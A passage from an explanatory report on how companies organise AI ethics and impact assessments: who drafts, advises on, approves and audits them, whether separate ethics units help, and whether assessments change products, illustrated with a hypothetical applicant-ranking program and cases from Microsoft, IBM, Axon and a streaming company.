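The auditor also checks whether the company has a suitable process and follows it, not whether each product is ethically acceptable. The ranking program's developer could assess the career-break problem, record it, accept the remaining risk and still be certified. The developer would not have to publish the assessment, so a rejected applicant would not learn about the problem from the certificate.

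Certification doesn't replace legal duties. The EU is developing separate standards for complying with the AI Act, and a hospital required to do an Article 27 assessment would still have to do it if its supplier were certified. China's 2026 measures encourage organisations to certify their ethics management systems, but the review is still required.

Certification is most useful as evidence that a developer not covered by Article 27 has a working assessment process. The companies that most need such a process are less likely to seek certification, because a company that sees no point in assessing its products has little reason to pay an auditor unless its customers insist.

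## Who carries out the assessment?

Several people usually share the work. At the companies that describe their arrangements in most detail, someone close to the product does the first assessment, and a central office or committee handles the riskiest cases. There appears to be no published count of companies that work this way.

### Four separate tasks

An assessment involves four tasks, and a company can give each one to a different person. For the applicant-ranking program, the developer might divide them like this:

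| Task | What it involves | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in the assessment | Describing the system, listing harms and proposing mitigations | The product manager, with test results from the engineers |
| Advising | Pointing out missed harms and suggesting changes, without the power to insist on them | An employment lawyer or an ethicist |
| Approving | Accepting or refusing the residual risk | A committee of senior managers |
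| Checking afterwards | Finding out whether teams answered accurately and made the changes they promised | An internal auditor who reads a sample of old assessments |

The word "oversight" can mean advising, approving or checking. If a company says its ethics committee oversees AI, the committee might have to approve every launch, or it might only discuss policy twice a year. A committee that only discusses policy could not stop the ranking program from going on sale with the career-break problem.

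Staff can be just as unsure who is responsible. In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some professionals said that departments did not want to be responsible for AI compliance and thought another department should do it, especially the paperwork. Compliance teams were often cut off from the people who ran the systems, so they struggled to enforce anything.

### The product team on its own

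In the simplest arrangement, the product team carries out the whole assessment. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In the older studies, ethics work often depended on individual employees who happened to care about it. Some developers discovered biases by accident or began checking for them after talking to a colleague. Studies published since 2023 describe more specialised jobs, including AI ethics specialists, policy analysts and engineers who work on responsible AI.

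Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, which has an interest in the field looking more professional, but they also report many failings. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia, so the trend mainly reflects Western companies.

People who are not engineers often coordinate the work. Deng and colleagues found that user-experience staff, who study how people use a product, and program managers often do this for tasks such as making a model's behaviour easier to understand. They can pass on what users have told them, but someone would still have to speak up for people who are affected by a product without using it, such as job applicants screened by a hiring tool.

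One manager surveyed for *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) worked at a company with fewer than five workers. A company that size could hire an outside reviewer but could hardly set up a separate assessment unit.

Some large companies also leave much of the decision to their product teams. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes companies whose central teams offer templates, toolkits and training but often don't require anyone to use them. Local teams interpret the company's principles differently, depending on their field, region and experience. Two offices of the same company could build similar hiring programs and assess only one. Teams were more likely to use the central material if it was built into software they already used.

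Meta's plan to automate most of its reviews also shifts work to product teams.

### Microsoft's central office

At Microsoft, product teams work through the impact assessment. The company's Office of Responsible AI defines "restricted uses", which are subject to specific limits, and periodically updates the list. Microsoft says teams must notify the Office and take additional steps if a use is "sensitive".

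This lets a few specialists concentrate on the products most likely to do serious harm. But the Office depends on what product teams tell it. If the ranking program's team described it as a tool for sorting documents, the specialists might never learn that it affects who gets a job. Microsoft's quality checks on teams' answers are meant to catch such errors.

Microsoft reorganised its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, in 2026. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* calls this a "comprehensive re-engineering" in response to systems that link several models and tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* that the new version has separate parts for models, platform services and applications.

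The change could clarify who should answer which questions. For a hiring program, the team behind the model could explain the training data, and the team behind the application could examine the effect on applicants. However, some harms come from the combination. A model might score applicants with unbroken careers slightly higher, and an application that shows recruiters only the top ten names could turn that small difference into a rejection. Someone has to examine the model and the application together to find such harms.

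### IBM's focal points and board

IBM places people with ethics training, whom it calls "focal points", inside its business units. According to IBM (2024), they are the first contact for concerns, and they identify problems, reduce the risks of each use and refer cases to a central board when necessary. IBM calls this process the Tech Ethics Use Case Assessment.

IBM's Responsible Technology Board brings together people from different disciplines and makes decisions about products, services, policy and research. Its co-chairs are the company's global AI ethics leader and its chief privacy and trust officer, according to Security Intelligence, an IBM publication. The board received its mandate in 2019 as the AI Ethics Board. IBM has since renamed it, and its remit now covers "AI and other emerging technologies".

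The focal points know their products better than a distant committee could. But they represent the business whose products they assess, so they are not a separate unit. They also decide which cases to send to the board. A focal point who thought career breaks were a minor issue could handle the ranking program alone, and the board might never hear about it.

### Companies outside the software industry

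Two telecommunications companies, Telefónica and Vodafone, described their arrangements to the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, who published the accounts without verifying them.

At Telefónica, "Responsible AI Champions" lead the work in each business unit. The company trains them in the technical and ethical sides of AI. The Global Compliance Officer oversees the system through the department responsible for digital compliance and data protection. The board of directors approved the company's AI principles in 2024, but its role in individual products is unclear.

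Vodafone's AI Governance Board, made up of senior leaders, is responsible for strategy, policy and dealing with threats. A Responsible AI Office supports the board and shares responsibility with the security and privacy teams for making sure that staff use AI ethically and follow the rules.

| Company | First assessment | Advice and support | Oversight or decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Product team | Office of Responsible AI | Additional steps for sensitive uses, after the team notifies the Office |
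| IBM | Focal points in the business unit | Focal points | Responsible Technology Board |
| Telefónica | Responsible AI Champions lead the work in business units | Responsible AI Office and other specialist teams | Global Compliance Officer |
| Vodafone | Not specified | Responsible AI Office, with security and privacy teams | AI Governance Board |

The table leaves out checking because the telecommunications companies give little detail about it. Telefónica generally reviews its policies every two years, or sooner if necessary. Such a review can show that a rule is out of date, but not that a product team ignored it. Vodafone's Office is responsible for ensuring compliance, but it is unclear from the account whether anyone rereads finished assessments.

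The software company SAP requires an ethics assessment for every AI project, and several levels of management oversee these assessments. A steering committee that includes top managers meets "biannually", managers from different parts of the business hold reviews every quarter, and a committee of technical experts and project leads meets every month. In its account, SAP explains how these groups keep its AI governance up to date but does not say which of them can reject a project.

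Google is harder to place, because its statement that experts review its AI launches would be true of almost any of these arrangements.

### Privacy and legal departments

Many companies gave the job to staff who already handled personal data. For *Management Structures and Functions*, Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues (2024) interviewed companies between 2017 and 2019 about "data ethics", which included bias and manipulation by AI. Most had made a privacy manager responsible for it. One privacy manager said colleagues kept bringing the team questions that went far beyond privacy, until it became "the de facto ethics team". The researchers concluded that this had happened more by default than by design.

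Legal departments were another common choice because they already examined uses of data throughout the company and were well placed to notice problems. One interviewee preferred the legal department to the compliance department because lawyers were used to judging uncertain risks, while compliance staff were used to clear rules. The distinction is sensible because an ethics assessment has few clear rules, although a lawyer may also concentrate on the risk of being sued.

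In a 2019 survey by Hirsch and colleagues, almost 90% of respondents said their company had a chief privacy officer, but only 17% said it had a chief data ethics officer. The sample probably overrepresented companies that took data ethics seriously, so the share of all companies with a chief data ethics officer may have been even lower.

Privacy departments still have a large role, but Berrick found in 2024 that chief privacy officers and their staff were not usually equipped to lead AI governance alone. They needed support from senior people in other departments. More companies were also making internal teams responsible for AI risks, but they had not agreed on whether one team should have all the responsibility.

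A privacy officer can offer the ranking program's developer a working process and contacts in every department, but may have little experience of harms such as the career-break problem. One executive in the interviews had responded by renaming the company's privacy programme and expanding it to cover everything the company did with data.

### Ethics committees

The ethics committees that Hirsch and colleagues studied generally included people from legal, privacy, security, communications, data analysis and engineering, along with the business unit whose project was under discussion. Some companies added staff from government affairs or corporate social responsibility. Where a company had both a committee and an ethics officer, the committee usually decided the highest-stakes cases.

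In the 2019 survey, 33% of respondents said their company used an internal committee or similar body to formally review ethical risks. More than 40% said their company had only an informal process or none at all. Both figures are old, and the researchers expected committees to become more common.

Some companies give a central team a much broader job. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes AI governance teams at technology and consulting firms that decide which AI ideas to pursue. They also staff the projects, assess the risks, check regulatory compliance and support development. These teams can consider ethics before anyone has spent much money on a product. But a team that chose the ranking program and found the engineers to build it would later have to assess its own choice.

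### Outside experts and employee representatives

Companies can ask outsiders to do any of the four tasks. China's rules, for example, let an organisation without its own ethics committee use an outside centre. More often, outsiders give advice. Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly consult experts such as doctors and medical ethicists, and ask users to help test products. Users usually take part indirectly, through the company's own researchers, and tend to do so after the team has settled the main features.

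Cost and timing can keep staff from getting the outside help they want. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, attempts to involve experts in evaluating a model failed because the budget was too small and the experts' schedules did not fit the project's. Privacy rules can also stop a company from showing its data to the people best able to interpret it.

The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS has a more permanent arrangement, an Indigenous Advisory Council that advises it on AI ethics, particularly where AI affects Indigenous peoples. With the council's guidance, TELUS raised concerns about stereotyped and inaccurate AI images of Indigenous people and publicly promised not to make such images with AI. The council's role was advisory, but because the promise was public, outsiders can notice if TELUS breaks it.

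Employees can also take part through their representatives. The German chemicals company BASF says it makes sure employee representatives agree with each use of AI tools. These representatives may be better than a product team at spotting harm to staff, such as intrusive monitoring. They would have less reason to consider harm to rejected job applicants, who do not work for the company.

Companies very rarely mention external checks in their public documents. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO studied 2,972 companies, and about 9% of them (roughly 267) said they had measures to reduce bias. Only 2% of that group, or about five companies, mentioned a third-party audit.

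### How many companies disclose each structure

Companies are much more likely to disclose oversight by senior people than a body devoted to ethics. These figures come from the same study.

| Structure | Share of all 2,972 companies | Approximate number |
|---|---:|---:|
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% | 1,189 |
| Additional team or resource for AI governance | 31% | 921 |
| AI ethics committee | 3.8% | 113 |
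| AI safety and security taskforce | 2.5% | 74 |
| External AI ethics advisory board | 0.8% | 24 |

The study also gives a figure of 11% for companies that rely on a data protection officer, but it is unclear what this is a percentage of. The Foundation and UNESCO introduce it as a share of the companies with an additional team or resource, which would mean that about 101 companies rely on one, fewer than the 113 with an ethics committee. But in the same passage they call the data protection officer the most popular option and say that companies mentioned committees much less often.

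The contradiction disappears if the 11% refers to all 2,972 companies, because about 327 would then rely on a data protection officer. It also disappears if the figures for ethics committees and taskforces refer only to the 921 companies with a team or resource, in which case about 35 would have an ethics committee. The first explanation seems more likely, since the study presents the 3.8% as a share of "companies" and confuses the same two denominators in its key statistics on impact assessments. The 11% should still be quoted with the caveat that it is unclear which group of companies it refers to.

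The number of S&P 500 companies giving a board committee responsibility for AI more than tripled in 2025, according to an analysis by the consultancy EY cited by the Foundation and UNESCO. They also cite a Deloitte survey in which only 14% of boards regularly discussed AI. A board that rarely discusses AI is unlikely to read the assessment of a particular hiring program.

Only 15.4% of the companies, or about 458, say they can trace the ethical effects of their AI to a responsible person or organisation at each relevant stage, which is a better indication of how many have made someone answerable. At least 730 companies therefore disclose board or committee oversight but not this traceability.

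Larger companies report more of every structure. The study compares companies worth at least $50 billion with those worth less than $2 billion:

| Structure | Largest companies | Smallest companies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dedicated AI oversight body | 50.8% | 30% |
| Dedicated AI governance resources | 46.5% | 22% |
| Independent AI ethics resources | 16.4% | 6% |

"Independent AI ethics resources" probably covers more than committees and external boards. At most 4.6% of all companies have either of those, yet even among the smallest companies, 6% have independent resources. The category might include a single ethics officer or a contract with a consultant. It is also unclear whom these resources are independent of, so the 16.4% is not a count of separate units.

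### What employees say about responsibility

In a survey by Baldwin and colleagues, managers of AI projects were more likely to name the developers than a specialist department as mainly responsible for making sure that AI followed ethical principles. The survey covered 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. The researchers put this question only to those in management roles, and the 61 who answered could choose more than one option.

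| Who is responsible | Managers who chose this answer |
|---|---:|
| AI development team | 64% |
| Upper management | 64% |
| AI ethics committee | 43% |
| Legal and compliance team | 43% |

The overlap makes the answers hard to interpret. A manager who ticked all four boxes might work at a company that divides tasks carefully, or at one where everyone assumes someone else is doing the work.

In the same survey, 55% of managers said their company had set up an AI ethics committee, compared with the 3.8% of companies that disclose one. Part of this gap must come from who took part in the survey. The respondents worked on AI, whereas many of the 2,972 companies only buy it. Baldwin and colleagues recruited respondents through a paid survey website and online forums, and some worked for universities or governments, where ethics committees have a longer history. Some companies probably also have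 committees they never mention in public.

Only three AI ethicists answered the survey. They said they evaluated systems at particular project milestones or after an incident, and none reported doing so continuously or before deployment. Three people are too few to represent the profession, but their answers suggest that employing an ethicist does not guarantee an ethics review before launch.

### Having a unit does not show that it does the assessments

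More companies disclose an AI governance team than disclose any AI impact assessment. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO counted about 921 with a team or resource and 836 with an assessment, so at least about 85 disclose a team but no assessment. Only about 149 companies disclose an ethical assessment, so more than 80% of the companies with a team disclose no ethical assessment, even if all 149 have a team. Those teams may be doing assessments that their companies don't disclose, or they may be writing policies, training staff and answering questions about chatbots.

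More companies have an ethical assessment than have an ethics committee, so some must give the work to someone other than a committee.

Baldwin and colleagues come closest to measuring who does the assessments. They asked employees whether their company carried out risk and impact assessments, including ones related to ethics, but not who carried them out. About 53% of the analysts who write requirements for AI systems said yes, as did 64.5% of 107 developers and eight of 13 people in quality assurance. One analyst added that "another unit is responsible".

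An employee can know that the company does assessments without having worked on one, so these answers do not show that analysts and developers take an active part, contrary to the researchers' suggestion. The respondents also had very different activities in mind. One developer described security and compliance checks by the security team, and another wrote only "Peer reviews".

Surveys that ask which department "owns" AI governance have a similar limitation, because a privacy department could own the policy while product teams fill in every form. A better survey would ask who wrote the company's most recent assessment, who approved it, whether anyone checked it later, and who each of those people reports to.

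## Does a separate unit do it better?

A separate unit is probably better than a product team at challenging and approving an assessment, but worse at writing the first draft. It has little advantage if the product team can keep information from it or launch without its consent. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from interviews with ethics staff, experience in banking and privacy, and a few public disputes.

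### Arguments for separation

Companies pay product teams to ship products. If the manager of the applicant-ranking program discovered the career-break problem a month before launch, a three-month delay to fix it would count against her at her next performance review, and the applicants it helped would not appear in any figure her bosses look at. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* that technology workers' promotions tended to depend on launch deadlines and product metrics, not on ethical diligence.

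A company could try to solve this by changing what it rewards. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports that some ethics staff have agreed joint performance targets with product teams. But a target usually needs a number. Ali and colleagues report that when ethics staff recommended fairness tools, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. Reviewers whose pay doesn't depend on the launch avoid this problem, though they may lean towards rejecting products, because they can expect blame for approving a harmful one and little credit for approving a useful one.

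A product team may also be too familiar with its product to question it. An engineer who removed applicants' sex from the ranking program's data may sincerely believe that the program can no longer disadvantage women, without considering that it might still do so by penalizing career breaks. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) describe a social media company employee whose job was explicitly to counter product teams' belief that they knew best how to define and solve problems. They also found that companies sometimes treated engineers as the best judges of whether a harm was technically realistic, which left the engineers free to dismiss it.

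But a colleague from another department may have the same blind spots. Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics staff often worked within the industry's usual assumptions, such as the belief that technology can fix social problems. A separate unit with those assumptions might suggest a better way to process career gaps without asking whether software should rank applicants at all. Hiring people with different experience would probably help more than moving existing staff into a separate unit.

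If the ranking program's team approves its own assessment, an employer thinking of buying the program also can't tell whether the approval is honest or just convenient. The developer's directors have the same problem, because they hear about the risks from the people who created them. A separate unit helps the directors most. Job applicants have less reason to trust it, since its members still work for the company.

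### Arguments against separation

Separate reviewers often see a product when it is too late to change much. Ali and colleagues report that product teams commonly consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it. Ethics staff had better experiences when teams consulted them at the ideas stage. By the time the ranking program is ready to sell, a reviewer who thinks software shouldn't rank applicants has little chance of being heard. An ethicist on the product team could have raised that objection at the first meeting.

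Companies can fix the timing by making early review compulsory. Ahlawat and colleagues found that at companies with established release reviews, product teams expected the review and so had to think about harms in advance. Some of these reviews were optional at first, and one participant recalled "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part.

Reviewers also depend on the product team for facts. In one case that Ahlawat and colleagues describe, the product team did not give ethics staff access to a version of the system that behaved like the one customers would use, so the staff had to write their own programs to collect its outputs. A right of access would have solved that problem, but it would not have been enough for some other models. Those had poor documentation and their original developers had left, so even the team in charge didn't fully understand them.

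The hardest objection to answer is that engineers can stop thinking about ethics if their company has an ethics department. Ali and colleagues found that some product staff saw the work as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all of it to ethics staff, who knew less about the model. A director outside the ethics team said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, and that a small team could not keep auditing every product. He was right about the workload, but he also said he had never noticed an ethical problem around a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised racial bias in algorithms from his part of the company.

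Product teams don't necessarily handle ethics well on their own. Ahlawat and colleagues heard about some teams that made their own decisions without consulting ethics staff, and these teams' fixes sometimes missed the root cause. Ethics staff then had to correct or completely redo the work.

These objections are much weaker if the product team writes the assessment and a separate unit checks it, starting at the design stage. The ranking program's engineers would still have to look for harms, but they could not decide alone that they had looked hard enough. This works only if the unit is independent enough to disagree with them.

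### Six parts of independence

When a company calls its own reviewers "independent", the word can mean almost anything, so it is easier to check six separate features. The table applies them to the data protection officer, whom the GDPR requires public bodies and some companies to appoint. The officer advises on and monitors the organisation's use of personal data, and Article 38 of the GDPR protects the role.

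| Feature | Question to ask | Data protection officer |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Does the reviewer take orders from anyone responsible for the launch? | Takes no instructions on how to perform the role |
| Budget | Who can cut the reviewer's money or staff? | The organisation must provide the necessary resources |
| Access to information | Can the reviewer examine the product without the team's permission? | The organisation must give access to personal data and to the operations that use it |
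| Power to stop a release | Can the company launch after the reviewer says no? | No veto |
| Protection from dismissal | Who can dismiss the reviewer, and for what reasons? | The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for performing the role |
| Route to the board | Can the reviewer reach the top without going through a product manager? | Reports directly to the highest level of management |

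The features depend on one another. If a unit has a veto but no access to the product, it will approve whatever the product team chooses to describe. Even with full access, it may keep quiet about a problem it finds if it has no protection.

An organisation must ask its data protection officer for advice on a DPIA, but the officer does not write the assessment. Suppose an employer's officer finds that the ranking program collects details it doesn't need. She can examine the data, tell the chief executive and expect to keep her job, but the employer can use the program anyway. EU data protection authorities recommend that an organisation record its reasons when it rejects an officer's advice. That record could embarrass the employer if the regulator investigates.

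The protection from dismissal is also limited, because an employer can still dismiss the officer for other reasons, such as theft. A company that wanted to remove an awkward officer could look for such a reason. Germany allows dismissal only for just cause, a stricter rule that the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2022. The regulation also bars conflicts of interest. In 2023 the court explained that officers may have a conflict if their other duties include deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data, so the ranking program's product manager would be a poor choice.

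The GDPR gives an ethics officer none of this, unless the same person holds both posts. One man whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had started his company's AI ethics work and then left. He expected to have to blow the whistle if a serious problem surfaced around a launch, and he realised he had no protection.

### How banks divide the work

Many banks organise risk management in "three lines of defence". The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, identifies these as the business units, the risk management teams, and the internal audit and control functions. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapts the model to AI companies. This is how it could work for the ranking program:

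| Line | Who | Job |
|---|---|---|
| First | The product team and its managers | Assess the program, fix the career-break problem and answer for the result |
| Second | A responsible AI office | Supply expertise, monitor the team's work and challenge its conclusions |
| Third | Internal auditors | Check whether the first two lines do their jobs, and report to the board |

This arrangement partly answers the "somebody else's problem" objection, because the product team remains responsible for the risks it creates. It also provides different degrees of separation. The second line is outside the product team but within management, so the executives who want the program launched may also control the office that challenges it. All three lines may report to the board, but only the third is independent of management.

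Banking standards are meant to protect the second line by giving its head a strong position. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, summarises the requirements in *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*. A bank's chief risk officer should have enough stature, independence and resources, and access to the board. The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's dismissal. An AI company could adopt the dismissal rule for its head of ethics without giving up any control over its products.

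The model has well-known weaknesses, several of which ethics staff also complain about. According to Schuett, critics say that risk specialists can grow too close to the people making the profits and may lack the skill to challenge them. The specialists may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Extra layers cost money and can create false confidence, and one criticism is that putting several people in charge leaves no one really in charge.

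In 2022 Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduced risk. The model is popular, but that doesn't prove it works. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,500 internal auditors, 75% of those familiar with it said their organisation followed it, and its popularity had grown rapidly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Past scandals at organisations that used the model are weak evidence against it, because those organisations may have applied it badly.

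The evidence for internal audit alone is slightly better. One study that Schuett cites surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited with unaudited business units in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. This is close to the comparison needed for ethics assessments, but the study measured perceptions in a small sample, and the audit may simply have reassured the managers.

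Several writers want developers of the most capable AI models to build up internal audit, the third line. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, suggests that auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of risk and be a contact point for whistle-blowers. But auditors also slow work down, senior managers can gain too much influence over them, and their effectiveness depends heavily on their individual ability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) warns that without regular independent checks, risk processes can become "purely performative", but adds that internal auditors may lack technical expertise.

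An audit of this kind could also miss the ranking program's main problem. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that checks on frontier AI still mostly cover narrow technical areas. An auditor who looked only for dangerous capabilities would have no reason to read the CVs of people with career breaks.

### What ethics staff have said

Four interview studies describe what it is like to work in these arrangements. All the interviews took place before 2025, so they reflect past rather than current practice.

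| Study | Date | People interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | Published in 2019 | 17 people who led or championed ethics work at companies with more than 1,000 employees |
| Rakova and colleagues | Interviews in late 2019 | 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, 21 of them in the US |
| Ali and colleagues | Published in 2023 | 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies |
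| Ahlawat and colleagues | Interviews from February to July 2023 | 26 professionals from eight technology companies, all in the US |

In the earliest study, by Metcalf and colleagues, companies had not settled where ethics belonged in the organization. Some interviewees debated whether the person in charge of it should report to an executive focused on the company's internal work, such as the chief technical officer, or one who dealt more with the outside world, such as the chief legal counsel.

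Many people doing ethics work had no separate unit. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that 14 of their 26 interviewees worked alone on their ethics projects, and 11 did the work outside their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release. For these people, embedding ethics in ordinary teams meant extra work that their managers might not recognise.

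By 2023 more companies had dedicated staff, but those staff often lacked authority. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed a scientist whose company brought in its ethics team three months before an important launch. The message was, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company's well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures had not been enough to give the team a real say.

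Lack of authority also affected which products the unit examined. Ethics staff tended to work closely with product teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, according to Ali and colleagues. A voluntary service can spend most of its time on the teams that need it least. The ranking program's manager, for example, could avoid scrutiny by being too busy to reply.

Ethics staff who relied on persuasion had to build new relationships each time the people they had persuaded moved on. One intern had three bosses in a three-month internship because the company kept reorganising.

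Legal departments are also separate from product teams, and lawyers, like ethicists, can join a project late and know little about the model. But people listen to lawyers because ignoring them could be expensive. One participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer said a regulation required something, this would override any amount of disagreement from executives.

Opinions differ on whether ethics staff should have a veto. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran, several groups recommended giving people at many levels the power to stop an AI system, with no possibility of overruling them, though the participants had chosen to attend an event on responsible AI. Several people who run ethics reviews told Ahlawat and colleagues that they saw their job as supplying information. One thought it right that product managers made the final decision, because a model also has to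 be useful and affordable.

If the unit had an absolute veto, a cautious reviewer could block a program that treated applicants more fairly than the recruiters it replaced, and nobody could correct the mistake. A better rule might let the unit stop the launch until the board, or one of its committees, overruled the refusal in writing. The company could still take the risk, but there would be a record that its directors knew about it.

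These studies probably make product teams look worse than they are, since they mostly record the views of ethics staff, who have an interest in gaining more power. On the other hand, Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to take part because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so some of the worst cases may be missing.

Newer research suggests that the jobs have become more secure in some ways. Deng and colleagues, whose review runs to August 2025, found that staffing had improved somewhat in the latest studies, but a large gap remained between ethics work and ordinary AI development. Formal review boards were still fairly rare and often lacked clear authority.

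None of the four interview studies compares the results of separate and embedded assessment. Ahlawat and colleagues called for research on how different governance models affect outcomes, and only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used controlled experiments. Simply comparing companies would be misleading because they do not choose their structures at random. A company that sets up a separate unit after a scandal, for example, might have more harmful products than its rivals for reasons unrelated to the unit.

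### Axon's taser drone

Axon, the US company that makes Taser stun guns, had an outside AI ethics board that was independent in several ways. Its members were not Axon employees, so the company could not threaten their careers. Before any launch, they also considered a limited trial of police drones armed with Tasers, and in spring 2022 they voted eight to four against it.

On 2 June 2022, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. This was a much broader use than the police trial the board had rejected. Within days the company paused the project, and nine board members, a majority, resigned.

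The board had expertise and saw the idea early, so the usual complaint that outsiders arrive too late did not apply. But it could only advise. Axon was free to announce a product that most of the board opposed, and to change the proposal after the board had reviewed it. A release gate would work in such a case only if the company had to resubmit any substantially different version before announcing it.

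The members' independence may still have helped. They could resign together and explain why in public without much harm to their careers, which few employees could do. Their protest might have contributed to the pause, but Axon was also facing heavy outside criticism, so it is hard to know how much difference the board made. Axon had followed the same board's non-binding advice in 2019, when it accepted a recommendation not to put face-matching technology on its police body cameras.

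### Companies that closed their ethics teams

Companies can remove internal ethics units fairly easily. In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which had examined possible harms from its products. Twitter cut almost all of its machine-learning ethics team that November, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Meta also broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to work on generative AI.

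The closures do not prove that the teams were useless or that the companies stopped assessing their products. Microsoft lost people who worked closely with designers but kept its more central Office of Responsible AI, so its decision is little evidence against separate units. Meta moved in the other direction, from dedicated teams towards staff spread among its products. Comparing Meta's assessments before and after the change could have been a good test of the two arrangements, but outsiders were unable to do so.

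The closures show that a unit's independence depends partly on who controls its budget. Executives could move all four teams' funding elsewhere without the approval of any outside body. A team that regularly delays profitable launches gives those executives a reason to close it. The units that survive long enough for researchers to study may therefore be the ones that cause their companies the least trouble.

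A unit that might be closed can behave differently long before anyone loses a job. Companies laid off several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, some of them after the interview. Others said their teams scaled back their ambitions when money was tight because colleagues saw ethics work as optional. A unit in that position might approve the ranking program mainly to prove itself helpful.

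## Do assessments change what companies build or release?

Assessments sometimes change products. Companies have described refusing projects and narrowing releases after an internal review, and researchers at one streaming company credit assessments with several improvements. But none of these companies has published the share of its assessments that led to a change, so outsiders can't tell whether such cases are typical.

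### What counts as a changed decision

The table lists five possible results of an assessment of the applicant-ranking program, starting with the least burdensome for the developer.

| Result | Example | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The team writes a document | The assessment mentions career breaks | The dated assessment |
| The team promises a mitigation | It plans to delete the feature that measures gaps between jobs | An entry in the work plan with a named person and a deadline |
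| The team delivers the mitigation | Engineers delete the feature | The change in the code, with test results from before and after |
| The company delays or narrows the release | It sells the program only to employers who agree to read some low-ranked CVs | The original launch plan, the final plan and a written reason for the difference |
| The company refuses the product | It abandons the program | A dated decision that names the harm as the reason |

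Each record also has to link the change to the assessment. Engineers may have planned to delete a feature anyway because it slowed the program down. Launch plans are especially hard to interpret because software is often late for ordinary reasons. Microsoft released Copilot Health in phases, starting with selected US adults. This limited the release, but companies also phase launches to manage demand.

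A company can deliver a mitigation that doesn't work. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which people using fairness tools tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring a person's sex, which can leave indirect bias in place. Test results are therefore better evidence that a mitigation works than a change in the code.

Outsiders can check some mitigations. Microsoft says Copilot Cowork asks for the user's explicit approval before it takes a sensitive action, and any customer can test that. But a customer can't tell whether a reviewer demanded the safeguard or the designers had planned it all along.

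The table is ordered by cost to the company, not by benefit to the public. Fixing a program that ranks 400,000 applicants could do more good than refusing one client who then buys a similar program elsewhere.

### A study of 107 assessments at a streaming company

The most detailed evidence from inside a single company comes from a large music and podcast streaming company that operates in more than 180 countries. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analysed 107 assessments and eight interviews there in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*.

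In 2021 the company set central requirements for teams that build algorithmic systems. It trained the teams and assigned each one a representative, who helped complete the assessment, reviewed it and turned the problems into a plan of work. The template had more than two dozen questions, and the researchers analysed the answers to nine of them. Those nine covered:

- whether the team had measured unequal outcomes for creators or listeners
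- whether anyone had made changes to address potential harms
- what level of harm would require a correction
- the realistic worst case
- the system's overall risks
- the sources of those risks, such as the training data
- effects further down the line
- obstacles to testing the system
- what outside advice or auditing would help most.

The assessments covered systems for personalisation, recommendations and subscriptions, some of which did not use AI. The researchers report that the assessments included a significant portion of the personalisation and recommendation systems that product teams had identified as high priority. The assessments could therefore have missed a system if its team underestimated its importance. The paper doesn't give the company's total number of systems, so readers can't calculate what share was assessed.

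Teams did find specific problems. One system automatically compiled an artist's songs, but only for artists with a minimum number of tracks, which put newcomers at a disadvantage. Listeners in new markets could get worse recommendations because the company had less data about them. Fraud checks could block genuine customers. An outside assessor might not have known the systems well enough to spot the track minimum.

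It is much less clear what the teams did next. They had to state whether they had measured unequal outcomes and whether they had made changes, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 107 answered yes to either question.

Its description of the remedies also combines changes that teams had made with changes they could make. The remedies include more testing, removing data or features, retraining models and changing how editors choose content.

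Even a count of the yes answers could overstate the effect of assessments. A team that had fixed a bias a year before its assessment could truthfully report a change that the assessment didn't cause.

Ashar and colleagues credit the assessments with five results:

- formal projects that improved recommendations and search
- better data for tracking the platform's effects
- less use of data
- extra safeguards against promoting content unintentionally
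- help with the company's work on dangerous, deceptive and sensitive content.

Some of these are completed changes, but none is a delayed release or a rejected product. The list has no numbers, dates or product names, so the improvement to search could be anything from a minor adjustment to a new ranking method. The researchers acknowledge that assessments don't always lead to solutions or have a visible impact.

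### Who wrote the streaming study

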